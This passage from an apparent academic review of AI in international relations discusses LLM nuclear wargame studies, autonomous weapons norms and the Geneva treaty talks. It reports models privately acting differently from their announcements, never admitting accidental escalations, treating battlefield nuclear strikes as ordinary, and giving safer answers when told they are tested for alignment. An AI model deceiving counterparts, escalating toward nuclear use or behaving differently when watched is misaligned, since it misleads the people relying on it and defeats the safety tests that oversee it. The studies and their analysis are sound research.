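Researchers began to test this with language models in 2024. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known early studies. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now several generations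 old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led opposing nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 warheads and a far bigger army.

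On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 steps adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The steps ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each step but not its number.

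The side that chose the higher step gained territory, which represented any kind of strategic advantage, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Any action at the nuclear level, including threats and displays, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side was ahead at the deadline won.

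| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both by accident | Once, by choice |

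GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, and its opponents learned that they could exploit this. With one, it reached the level of nuclear use in every game. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was well ahead one turn before the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and Claude lost.

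The deadline probably did matter, although the numbers are small. If GPT-5.2's six losses to other models had been scattered at random over its twelve games, all four games without a deadline would have been losses only one time in 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible alternative is that the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. Players read in one scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". However, GPT-5.2 also reached the level of nuclear use in all four of its games in the two other deadline scenarios, which lacked such explicit wording.

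### Did the models deceive each other?

Payne reports that Claude built trust and then abused it. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, which includes nuclear threats and first strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

Part of this pattern could arise without any deceit, because Payne sorted the results by the action taken. A player who rolled one die for its announcement and another for its action would look just as cunning, because whenever the action was a six, the announcement would be lower five times out of six. Claude's overall record is a fairer measure. It exceeded its announcements on 18 per cent of turns and fell short of them on 10 per cent, which is a real but modest tendency to go further than it announced.

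According to Payne's appendix, a player saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action that accompanied it. A false announcement could therefore damage a player's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about that turn's action. The models' private notes are better evidence of intent. Gemini, for example, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait".

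### Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

The games offer some support for Schelling's view of commitment. All three models wrote about credibility and resolve, and GPT-5.2 lost games in which it had the larger nuclear arsenal because nobody expected it to use the weapons. The games offer less support for his suggestion that seeming slightly mad can be an advantage. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, far more often than the other models, and won the fewest games.

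Payne also concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents backed down on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. After the other 208, they either escalated or carried on as before, but Payne's count does not separate the two. He also doesn't report how often players backed down when nobody had threatened them, so his data cannot show whether the threats helped, hurt or had no effect. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and seldom acted on them, so the finding is largely about one model's empty threats.

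His claim about mutual credibility has even weaker support. Payne argues that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it, because two copies of Claude that rated each other as credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility and played for 40 turns without a nuclear strike, while two copies of Gemini had low credibility with each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Each pair played only one game, each in a different scenario. At most, these games show that credibility does not guarantee peace. Its effect depends on what the other side finds credible, and GPT-5.2's opponents found its restraint credible.

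Herman Kahn argued that the side more willing to climb to the next step of the escalation ladder gains leverage over the other. Claude won every game that had no deadline this way, but the rules almost guaranteed that result because they gave territory to whoever chose the higher step. Kahn also wrote about firebreaks, thresholds that both sides hesitate to cross. The models' only firebreak was before all-out war, while human leaders since 1945 have kept to one before any use of nuclear weapons. At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, and the models described battlefield nuclear strikes as an ordinary tool.

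The results supported Jervis's hypotheses only in part. He expected leaders to see their rivals as more hostile than they are, and only Gemini did so. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, its predictions were on average 55 points too high. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average 43 points too low, and it lost games because it consistently underestimated its rivals. Jervis also expected leaders to interpret accidents as deliberate, and the models did. Accidents happened in 18 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider admitting them, but no model ever did, and opponents treated the accidental moves as evidence of bad character.

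Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. Each time it chose a lesser action, once describing its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated that action to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, turns this count into a deliberately misleading headline. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the count doesn't measure how often real accidents would happen.

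Payne thinks the results also challenge structural realism, because equal capabilities led to very different outcomes depending on which model was playing. This would be a problem for a theory that predicted how individual crises unfold, but Waltz's structural realism does not make such predictions.

### Why nobody made a concession

The models never used any of the ladder's eight steps for conceding, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to yield.

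The scoring is a simpler explanation. Payne's game is zero-sum, so one side gains whatever territory the other loses. Nuclear strikes wear down the armies, but no player loses points for dead citizens. Because fighting itself doesn't reduce the players' combined score, Fearon's bargaining range is empty, and a player that concedes gives up points and gets nothing in return. The models could see the territory score and often referred to it in their notes. A human who cared only about winning this game would not concede either.

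Under another rule, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one of the players had used a nuclear weapon. This gave a player a reason to use one first, so that its threats to destroy cities would count for more, whether or not the models inferred this.

League and Dawson found similar signs that the aim of the game matters. In their border crisis, the AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war in the first version, and again when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the instructions told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, so they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves.

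### Models that have read the theory

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to the models' training data. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, and the classics by Schelling, Kahn and Jervis are mostly about threats and resolve. Far fewer authors have explained how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training data.

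If this is right, a model that reasons like Schelling is poor evidence that he was right, just as a student who repeats a textbook in an exam doesn't confirm that the textbook is correct. Sometimes the source is the model's own instructions. In every game about rising and declining powers, Payne found talk of closing windows of opportunity, which he counts as strong support for the theory that such powers are prone to fight. But Claude's notes attribute the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to the instructions. League and Dawson saw another kind of repetition in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

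The results that the books do not predict are more informative. A model that had only absorbed Cold War history would have learned that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Panda and Reddie also object to treating these games as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement, and that models playing each other provide data only about models. League and Dawson reply that machine judgement deserves study too if machines are going to advise leaders. Both points are right, since Payne's games cannot show how future presidents would behave but can show what advice they might get. Even for that purpose, the games leave out most of the system around a president. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis.

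### The same model in different tests

For Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose whether to do nothing, threaten force or use force, either conventional or nuclear.

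Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much starker test. A model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, so the model made only the last move. Launching a nuclear strike would win at once, with no possible retaliation, and the instructions said the country's leaders expected to win.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
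|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, for 12 to 20 turns at most | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Make one final move that can win at once | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

Someone who had read only one of these studies would think GPT-5.2 either extremely dangerous or very restrained.

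Some of the gap comes from whether nuclear use is counted per game or per decision. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn will use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). The three models in Payne's games made 658 choices. By his count, which leaves out the last turn of each game, 28 of these were at the level of nuclear use or above. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent of choices. Nuclear use therefore occurred in 95 per cent of games but in 4 to 11 per cent of decisions, and headlines reported only the first figure.

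Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when its side was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs with English prompts and in none with Japanese prompts. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason entirely in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. The language of reasoning therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest comes from the language of the prompt. Touchent suspects that Japanese vocabulary carries the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That may be part of the explanation, but five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

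In the benchmark, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons about 10 per cent of the time when they advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that this could reflect real differences in doctrine. The models' inconsistency when only the order of the options changed is harder to defend. A model's five answers were all the same on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

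Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, many of them newer than Payne's, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average to 7, and every model's score fell.

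The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12. The main change was that success and public support mattered less, so the models may not have become more concerned about civilians. Chupilkin used an explicit cue, but models can often work out from the situation alone that they are probably in a test. A reassuring result from a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a minister would get in practice.

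This instability matters for theory as well as for safety. A model that launches in English but holds back in Japanese, when the possible outcomes are the same, lacks the consistent preferences that game theory requires of a player. Human leaders also respond to how a question is worded, so the difference between them and the models is one of degree. But a rival can study a leader for years, whereas a software change or a new line in the instructions could alter a machine adviser's behavior overnight. The models Payne tested have already been superseded, and his results may not apply to their replacements.

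### Chess engines and long stand-offs

If machines play out a conflict differently from people, the difference might appear in chess, where the records are excellent. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between leading chess programs. It treated each position as a network, with links where pieces attacked or defended each other or controlled an empty square. It measured tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises as the links become denser. If each link counts once, two pieces linked only to each other score 1, and four pieces all linked to one another score 3.

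Tension rose quickly in the opening whether grandmasters or chess programs were playing. Grandmasters then exchanged pieces and simplified the position, while the programs left threats unresolved for much longer. Cerioli and colleagues cautiously suggest that AI might likewise allow more complicated stand-offs between states and make mistakes more damaging.

Computing power may explain much of the difference. Tension in human games also rose with skill and with more time to think, so people seem to simplify when they can no longer keep track of the position. High tension alone is not a sign of good strategy, because random moves produced higher tension than the moves of either grandmasters or programs. The study is also unclear about the peak, which is higher in human games according to the main text but higher in the programs' games according to an appendix.

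Chess is a weak comparison for international crises because the players can see the whole board, have nothing to bluff about and cannot both be ruined. The language models in Payne's simulated crisis did not play especially patiently. Most of their games ended in a knockout, and games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average.

### Using advice that varies

Payne acknowledges that no government proposes to let a language model lead it through a nuclear crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states will not hand the launch decision to AI, and that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to choose war. Advice that varies from run to run could have this effect. If a model recommends a strike in one run out of five, an official who wants a strike and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation to show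 the cabinet (1 − 0.8⁵). The cabinet would see a considered analysis but not the runs that disagreed with it.

Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat every question, shuffle the options and check whether the list leaves out answers that a model would otherwise give. When they let the models reject every option on a sample of questions, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine diplomacy with pressure. A leader who sees only a fixed list of options would miss those answers. A cabinet office could follow the same recommendations and report all the answers, including unwelcome ones.

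She could also write down her own judgement before reading the machine's, as the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did. Some of them still changed their answers, but at least they knew that they had. Writing it down would take a few minutes. Checking the 3,980 reports that the software left out would take her staff much longer, and in a fast crisis they could probably check only a random sample.

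## How rules and norms on human control are being made

A cabinet that checks only a random sample of the reports its software left out has set a standard for how much human judgement is enough, perhaps without discussing it. Armed forces make similar decisions about weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have debated human control of weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate a treaty. Constructivists have the most to say about where such standards come from, because they study how states come to see conduct as acceptable or shameful.

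### How a norm takes hold

Constructivists call a shared standard of appropriate behaviour a norm. It differs from a habit because people criticise those who break it. Nobody minds if a commuter takes a later train than usual, but people will object if he smokes on board. Governments accused of using chemical weapons nearly always deny it, as Syria's did, which suggests they know that others consider such weapons unacceptable.

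A norm may restrain a government that would gain from breaking it. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a nuclear taboo, a widespread feeling that using such weapons is unacceptable. A realist can reply that China or the Soviet Union might have retaliated and that the jungle offered few good targets.

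In 1998 Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm usually spreads. Campaigners persuade a few governments, which then persuade others. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, many more join quickly because they want to look respectable, and eventually officials follow it without thinking. The norm also needs the support of the states that matter most. About 60 states, including Britain and France, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed a treaty that December.

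### Standards that nobody debated

Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, argue that changes in military practice often come before debate rather than after it. When armed forces design, test and use a weapon, they establish "patterned ways of doing things", and people come to regard these as appropriate before any diplomat has discussed them. Most such routines fall far short of customary law, which forms only when states follow a practice because they accept it as legally binding.

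Armed drones are one example. No treaty bans them, so their legality depends on how a state uses them. After acquiring drones, some states began to treat targeted killing (the planned killing of particular people) as acceptable, a considerable departure from earlier understandings.

Their main case is air defence, where armed forces have used automatic systems for decades. The standard developed in stages:

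1. Missiles became too fast for people. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with guided missiles, and other navies started looking for defences that could react within seconds.
2. Engineers automated the work of detecting, tracking and ranking targets. In weapons like the Phalanx and the Patriot, they added modes that also fire automatically.
3. The operator's job changed from choosing targets to watching a screen, with a few seconds to object.
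4. Training made this normal. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an advisory board to the Pentagon found that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.
5. The armed forces responded to such accidents by trying to improve identification and training, and they kept the automatic modes.
6. When diplomats took up autonomous weapons in 2014, these systems were already in service around the world, and few governments wanted to give them up.

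As a result, having a person with a button and very little time to use it counts as human control in practice, though no parliament or conference has ever voted for that standard.

The history of the four twentieth-century weapons that Bode and Huelss compare only partly supports their argument. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons after using them in war, but they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before these were fully operational. States can therefore debate a weapon before they use it, though blinding lasers were probably easier to give up than a gun that stops missiles.

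### Is it a norm, or only power?

A sceptic could accept this account of air defence but deny that it involves a norm. The United States built the Patriot, sold it to its allies and trained their crews. Other countries bought or copied such systems because they work. A navy with a missile 20 seconds away would switch its gun to automatic whether or not anyone thought it proper. Waltz's theory already explains why states copy weapons that work, so the idea of appropriateness seems to add nothing.

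Showing that a norm matters, and not only power, requires finding people who use an old practice to justify a new one. Horowitz did this when he defended a future missile that nobody can recall by comparing it with today's radar-guided missiles. He used the older missile as a precedent, and his argument would work just as well for a country that owned neither weapon. A norm explains why new practices that build on old ones attract so little criticism, even if power may explain which practices spread.

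There is still little evidence that the norm itself affects how operators behave. It would help to find cases in which operators had ten minutes to check a target but saw no need to take that long, because ten seconds had become normal elsewhere.

### A ban for some weapons, limits for the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one banning certain autonomous weapons and the other regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a version of this since 2021. Its proposal would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict or explain, such as those that keep learning after launch, and weapons designed or used to attack people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, keep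 them away from civilians, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

This scheme would ban a sentry gun that shoots anyone who crosses a line. It would allow a Phalanx to fire at missiles, and might allow a Harpy drone to hunt radars over a small area for ten minutes if its operator could still stop it.

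Russia and the United States oppose such a treaty. At the November conference, according to JURIST, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The case for existing law is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. Armed forces must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapons they use. A commander already breaks the law by launching a drone onto a busy road if it cannot tell a bus from an army truck. A treaty drafted now might also ban machines that later prove less likely than a frightened soldier to harm civilians.

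But these rules require someone to judge the circumstances of an attack, and a commander who launches a missile on a six-hour flight cannot know what the circumstances will be in the fifth hour. Existing law does not limit the flight time. Most governments at the conference thought the law's drafters had not considered automated targeting.

Neither side's argument has much to do with crises between states. An uncrewed boat that sank a foreign warship in a disputed strait could stay within every limit the Red Cross proposes and still start a war. Incident agreements deal with that danger more directly.

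### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. The Convention is a framework to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. They have added five, the last in 2003.

In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. In 2023 they gave it a mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The word "instrument" is deliberately vague and covers both treaties and voluntary guidelines.

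The Dutch chair kept revising a draft, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* article, reports that American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight before the adoption.

The group did agree on a description of the weapons, after years of failing to. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that this leaves unclear which components belong to a system. An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a military weather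 station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text only requires the parts to be "operating together", so the station might count. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target, nobody can say beforehand which machines make up the weapon.

How broadly a treaty defines autonomous weapons affects what a state would give up by signing. A definition that included whole networks might bring much of the United States' targeting software under the treaty, while a very narrow one would restrict so little that almost any state could sign. In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off and that could learn by themselves, which few generals want.

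### Who wanted a treaty

Estimates of support for a treaty range from about 70 states to more than 160 because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts governments willing to negotiate from the expert group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the figure for the conference itself and includes states that were only open to negotiating a treaty. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) counts 130 states that have signalled support at some time.

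| States | What they backed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70 | Negotiations based on the expert group's draft | September 2026 |
| 98 | A binding treaty, or openness to negotiating one | November 2026 |
| 130 | A new treaty, in national statements | October 2026 |
| 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" | 29 October 2026 |

The last figure is the largest partly because the resolution did not specify a binding treaty. It comes from a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. Nine states abstained and five voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

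China, India and Ukraine did not vote against the resolution, though all three have military reasons to want autonomous weapons. This does not mean they would accept a ban. India's position appears to have softened, since it voted against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. Ukraine's restraint is perhaps more surprising, because Russian jamming cuts its crews' links to their drones every day.

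The United States moved in the other direction. It had voted for the 2023 resolution, which asked only for a UN report and did not commit any state to negotiations.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a finished draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed taking two years, with 15 days of negotiation in each.

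Russia held up the agenda on the first day because it wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's real target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

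Once the conference reached the mandate, the text became weaker almost by the hour. The table is based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which describes the closed meetings.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
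| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |
| Adopted shortly before 5:00 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

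Løvold clearly wants a treaty and relies on people who were present, but JURIST and other outlets report the same outcome. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The loss of "negotiate" probably matters less than the loss of "protocol". In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. That committee knew it was writing a treaty, but the experts in Geneva do not know what kind of document they are writing, so either opponent can dispute the purpose of any paragraph.

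Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because it is for the instrument itself, not only "elements of an instrument". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

### What the veto did

The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. If each of the 128 members had just a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). The General Assembly decides by majority, and 92 per cent of the states that took part in its October vote supported negotiations on an instrument. Much the same governments reached opposite results within a month under different rules. States may also vote more freely in the Assembly because its resolutions do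 not bind them.

A veto gives the most power to whoever cares least about reaching agreement. Russia's chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. If that was true, no argument made in the room could have changed Russia's position, which would have given Russia the kind of bargaining advantage Schelling described. The majority could not claim the same constraint, so it made the concessions.

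The war in Ukraine affected the talks. Reports of civilians killed by autonomous weapons there gave campaigners a reason to hurry, but the fighting also gave armies a reason to avoid committing to limits. The war was also behind Russia's quarrel with the European Union, which was not specific to autonomous weapons. The definition of an autonomous weapon seems to have played a smaller part on the final night, when delegates argued mostly about whether the result would be binding. That definition is still unsettled, and it will matter more when the experts have to write down what is forbidden.

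### Three theories and one result

Theorists seldom predict the result of a particular conference, so the outcome is not a direct test of their theories, but one can work out what each school would have expected.

Realists expect powerful states to refuse limits on weapons that may help them win. Liberal institutionalists would also doubt that states will agree to limits, because they expect rivals to cooperate when they can check on one another, and nobody has a good way to verify limits on software. Constructivists expect a growing majority of states to press the rest to accept limits, but they don't claim to know how long this will take.

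| School | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Two leading military powers blocked a binding treaty | China, another military power, did not vote against negotiations; the American vote changed in three years, though American power hardly did |
| Liberal institutionalism | The voting rule shaped the result, and the talks continue | Twelve years of meetings created little trust |
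| Constructivism | Opponents appealed to existing law instead of claiming a right to do as they liked; states now share a description of the weapons | Support passed a third of all states long ago, and the critical states did not follow |

The conference's failure to agree on a treaty mandate favours realism only slightly. Suppose that beforehand a realist would have put the chance of no mandate at 90 per cent, an institutionalist at 75 and a constructivist at 60. Someone who had considered the three theories equally likely should now give realism a probability of 40 per cent (0.9 / 2.25), institutionalism 33 and constructivism 27. The differences are small because failure was likely under all three theories. A treaty mandate would have been far more informative, cutting realism to 13 per cent (0.1 / 0.75).

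The theories may all be partly right, each explaining a different part of the same week's events. National interest may explain why the two powers objected, the consensus rule why their objection was decisive, and shared norms why they chose to defend it in legal terms. The change in the American vote also points to domestic politics, which structural realism leaves out.

### A treaty outside the Convention

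States that want binding rules can negotiate them without waiting for Russia and the United States. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 outside the Convention, without giving the main military powers a veto. Before the November conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a similar "parallel process" for autonomous weapons.

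A treaty of this kind would test the theories better than the conference did, because they predict different behavior from states outside it. A realist would expect those states to ignore the treaty. A constructivist would expect the stigma to affect them too, for example by making their allies reluctant to host the weapons. On Bode and Huelss's account, the result would depend heavily on timing, because armies will keep setting their own standards of supervision while diplomats draft the treaty.

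Both sides can cite the record on landmines. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it has hardly laid any since 1991. In 2024, however, it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, and five states that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since left the treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons would face this difficulty from the start, because some of the states whose participation matters most are already preparing to fight an enemy that uses them.

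## Whether the theories should be kept, amended or replaced

Realism, liberalism and constructivism can each explain part of the Geneva talks, because people conducted them. It is less clear that these theories can explain a clash between two uncrewed boats. Some scholars would keep the theories and treat a machine as one more instrument that its owner controls imperfectly. Others would add variables for what machines change. The most radical think the theories explain human decisions and will fail as people make fewer of them.

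### Captains, boats and the principal-agent model

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI does not change the nature of war. AI moves the people who use force further from the people who suffer it, as artillery, strategic bombing and guided weapons each did before.

Governments have also always acted through others. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the difficulty this creates in 1976, with what is now called the principal-agent model. A principal, such as an admiral, delegates a task to an agent, such as a captain. The captain may have his own aims, such as promotion, and he knows things the admiral does not about the situation (hidden information) and about his own conduct (hidden action).

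*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principal-agent model to software and lists its three costs. The first is what the principal pays for monitoring. The second is the limits that the agent accepts in advance, which economists call bonding. The third is the residual loss, the remaining damage from decisions that the principal would not have made.

The biggest difference between a captain and a machine is that a navy can punish the captain. Suppose he would gain 10 units from picking a fight against orders and lose 40 if the navy found out. He will obey as long as the chance of discovery is above 10 / 40, or 25 per cent, so the navy can deter every captain by checking slightly more than one patrol in four. Punishment can't deter an autonomous boat, so checking a quarter of its logs will find about a quarter of its bad decisions after the event but won't prevent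 any of the others.

| Part of the model | A captain | An autonomous boat |
|---|---|---|
| Differing aims | Promotion, safety, revenge | No ambitions, but its rules may not match what the navy meant |
| Hidden information | Sees what the admiral cannot | The same, and an enemy may have planted some of it |
| Hidden action | Can lie in his report | Can keep a full log, which may not explain its choice |
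| Monitoring | Finds misconduct and deters it | Finds faults but deters nothing |
| Sanctions | Court martial | None in service; the navy can punish people or change the software |
| Bonding | Oath, career, standing orders | Built-in limits, such as a boundary it cannot cross |

In some ways a machine is easier for a principal to control than a human agent. A navy that finds a fault in its autonomous boats can correct 200 of them overnight, whereas dismissing one captain frightens the others without correcting them. But *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can also change after the principal delegates a task to it, so a navy that tested its boats in spring may not know how they will behave in autumn.

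*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an American summary of agency law, according to which control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". An autonomous patrol boat comes close to being that automaton, so the problem lies in the commands instead. The boats in the strait fought each other without any disloyalty, while following rules that their admirals had approved.

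The model also roughly predicts how much a government will delegate. Suppose having an officer review a decision imposes a burden of 1 unit, and one unreviewed decision in 1,000 is wrong. Review is worthwhile if a mistake would do more than 1,000 units of harm. A navy should therefore let software schedule fuel deliveries but require approval before a boat fires on a foreign ship in peacetime. Governments that let guns shoot at missiles automatically but promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons are behaving roughly as the model predicts.

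Sanctions still work on the people involved with an autonomous weapon, including the companies that build it. *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation* (Kruck and Johansen, 2025) examines how states control the private experts behind these weapons. Governments have long faced this trade-off. They want the most capable experts, but experts are harder to supervise the more they know that the government doesn't.

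### Old theories, new players

*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) makes the fullest argument for keeping the bargaining theory of war. In its simplest form, the theory has four elements: the power to win, the costs of war, the demands each side makes, and uncertainty about any of these. AI can change all four, so scholars can analyse its effects without a new theory. AI can also change what states bargain over. If it improves military power, the United States has another reason to care who controls Taiwan, because factories there make advanced chips.

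Like Gartzke, Lindsay expects opponents to doubt the resolve of a state that fights with robots, and to attack people instead of the machines. He cites research by Gartzke and James Walsh on Pakistan, where militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. This is more direct evidence than Gartzke's analogy with wartime bombing, but militants without air defences might have reacted the same way to crewed jets.

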